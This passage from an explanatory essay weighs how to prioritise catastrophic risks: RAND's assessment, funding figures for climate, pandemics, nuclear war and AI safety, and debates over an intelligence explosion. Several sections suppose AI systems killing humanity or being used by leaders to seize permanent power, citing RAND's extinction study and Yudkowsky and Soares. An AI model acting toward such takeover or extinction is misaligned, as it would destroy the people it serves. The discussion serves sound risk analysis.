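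### RAND's assessment

Henry Willis and colleagues wrote RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* for the US Department of Homeland Security under the 2022 Act on catastrophic risk. It covers asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, climate change, nuclear conflict and AI. Willis and colleagues concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, mainly because of human activity.

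The assessment did not score the six hazards on a single scale. Geologists can estimate from past eruptions how often supervolcanoes erupt, but there is no such record for estimating the odds of an AI catastrophe, and a shared scale would make the two estimates look equally reliable. Without one, however, officials can't use the results directly to divide a budget. The assessment also treated AI partly as something that could amplify other dangers, including pandemics and nuclear war. This is sensible, but it means the six hazards overlap and can't be counted as separate shares of the total risk.

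The law requires a new assessment every ten years, which is a long time in AI development. RAND has since published a narrower study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which Michael Vermeer and colleagues asked how AI might kill everyone with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule out extinction but thought it would be extremely hard to cause. They considered nuclear war especially unlikely to cause it because some people would probably survive. The Lancet commission placed nuclear war in its top tier, so the two groups disagree about whether it belongs there.

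### Where the money goes

Large funders face the same choices with fewer rules. Coefficient Giving, an American funder known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, supports work on AI and pandemics as well as global health, scientific research and the welfare of farm animals. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, explained this approach in 2016 and called it "worldview diversification". The funder puts substantial money behind each of several moral outlooks that it finds plausible, even if one looks best. He argued that returns diminish as more money goes to any one outlook, and that building expertise in several fields makes it easier to change course later.

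The second reason is the option-value argument from the previous section, which is stronger for a funder with billions of dollars than for someone who gives once. The drawback is that staff have no common measure for the whole budget. They can compare two malaria programmes by the healthy years they save, but they have to rely much more on judgement to compare either with AI safety.

Figures for total spending on each risk are patchy, and they count different things:

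- For climate change, the Climate Policy Initiative counted about $1.9 trillion of public and private investment in 2023. Most of it went into things such as power plants and vehicles that people would partly have bought anyway.
- For pandemics, the World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that proper preparation would cost about $31 billion a year, including at least $10 billion in additional international funding. This is an estimate of need and not of spending.
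- For nuclear war, Christian Ruhl of the charity adviser Founders Pledge put philanthropic funding at roughly $30 million a year after the MacArthur Foundation withdrew. Government spending on diplomacy and inspections is far larger but hard to separate from ordinary foreign policy.
- For AI, an overview by Stephen McAleese put Open Philanthropy's safety grants at roughly $46 million in 2023. That leaves out the companies' own safety research, which may well be larger and which they seldom report separately.

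Dividing Ord's risk estimates by these four figures would give meaningless results, because the AI figure covers one funder while the climate figure covers much of the world's energy investment. The AI figure is also the most likely to be badly out of date. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation promised $25 billion for health research and resilience to AI, without saying how much would go to each or by when. Even a small part of that would be many times the 2023 grants, so a donor who calls AI safety neglected should check current funding.

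### The turn towards AI

In March 2025 80,000 Hours announced that it would put most of its new effort into helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence, while keeping its existing material on other problems. The general case for concentrating in this way runs roughly as follows:

1. AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people might arrive by about 2030.
2. It could cause an existential catastrophe, and it would change most other risks too.
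3. Very few people are preparing for it, given what is at stake.
4. Work done before it arrives will matter much more than work done afterwards.
5. So people who are free to choose should mostly work on AI now.

The fourth step is a strong reason to do AI work soon, but a weaker reason to abandon everything else. Suppose a pandemic project would be useful for 20 years, and there is a 40% chance that AI makes it irrelevant after five. Its expected useful life is then 14 years, so it keeps 70% of its value. The prospect of AI arriving early only moderately reduces the value of most other work, so the case for concentration must depend mainly on how much the AI work itself would achieve.

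In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the first two steps. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods and safety rules slow them further. They recommend building resilience, which would help under many views of the technology, and warn that policies designed to keep superintelligence out of the wrong hands could concentrate power. Their argument is about adoption, so fast progress in the laboratory does not refute it. But it is less reassuring about malicious users, who don't have to wait for cautious organisations to adopt AI.

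Some readers of the announcement worried that people suited to other causes would lose a source of advice. When a major adviser switches its focus to AI, other fields may lose a large share of their recruits, whereas one person switching leaves them almost unchanged. Those fields would be hard to rebuild if AI progress turned out to be slow.

### Preparing for several challenges at once

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, argues that once AI systems can do research, a century's worth of technological progress might take place within a decade. At ten times the historical speed, the three-year Manhattan Project would have taken less than four months, but legislatures and courts would not speed up to match.

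Such a decade would bring what they call grand challenges, which might include new weapons of mass destruction, leaders who use AI to seize permanent power, a race for resources in space, and digital beings whose interests might matter morally. Making AI systems do what their owners want would not solve these problems, because an obedient system would be very useful to a dictator.

MacAskill and Moorhouse advise leaving many problems until AI has been made safe and can help solve them. But some challenges will arrive before AI is able or trusted to help, and some decisions will be hard to reverse. For example, if one country has already claimed most of the resources in the solar system, advice on how to share them will come too late. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore favour working now on problems that arrive early or need long preparation, such as how to prevent extreme concentrations of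 power. They also favour work on getting decision-makers to use AI well.

Thorstad disputes the premise in a separate paper, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, so a huge increase in research effort may bring only a modest increase in progress. His main example is computer chips, whose steady improvement came to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is a good reason to doubt that discoveries would increase in proportion to the number of AI researchers, but progress could still be rapid, since that number could grow far more than eighteenfold. In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI made the related objection that progress also depends on experiments and equipment, which extra thinking cannot replace. If so, the grand challenges would be spread over more years, and institutions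 would have more time to respond.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object from the opposite direction, arguing in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should stop its development. If they are right and such AI is built, nobody will be left to govern space or protect digital beings. By the earlier arithmetic for surviving several risks, preparing for the later challenges would keep only 5% of its value if humanity had a 5% chance of keeping control of AI. Someone who puts the chance that low should work first on control or a halt, while someone who puts it at 90% could reasonably find that the neglected challenges offer more for the next $10 million.
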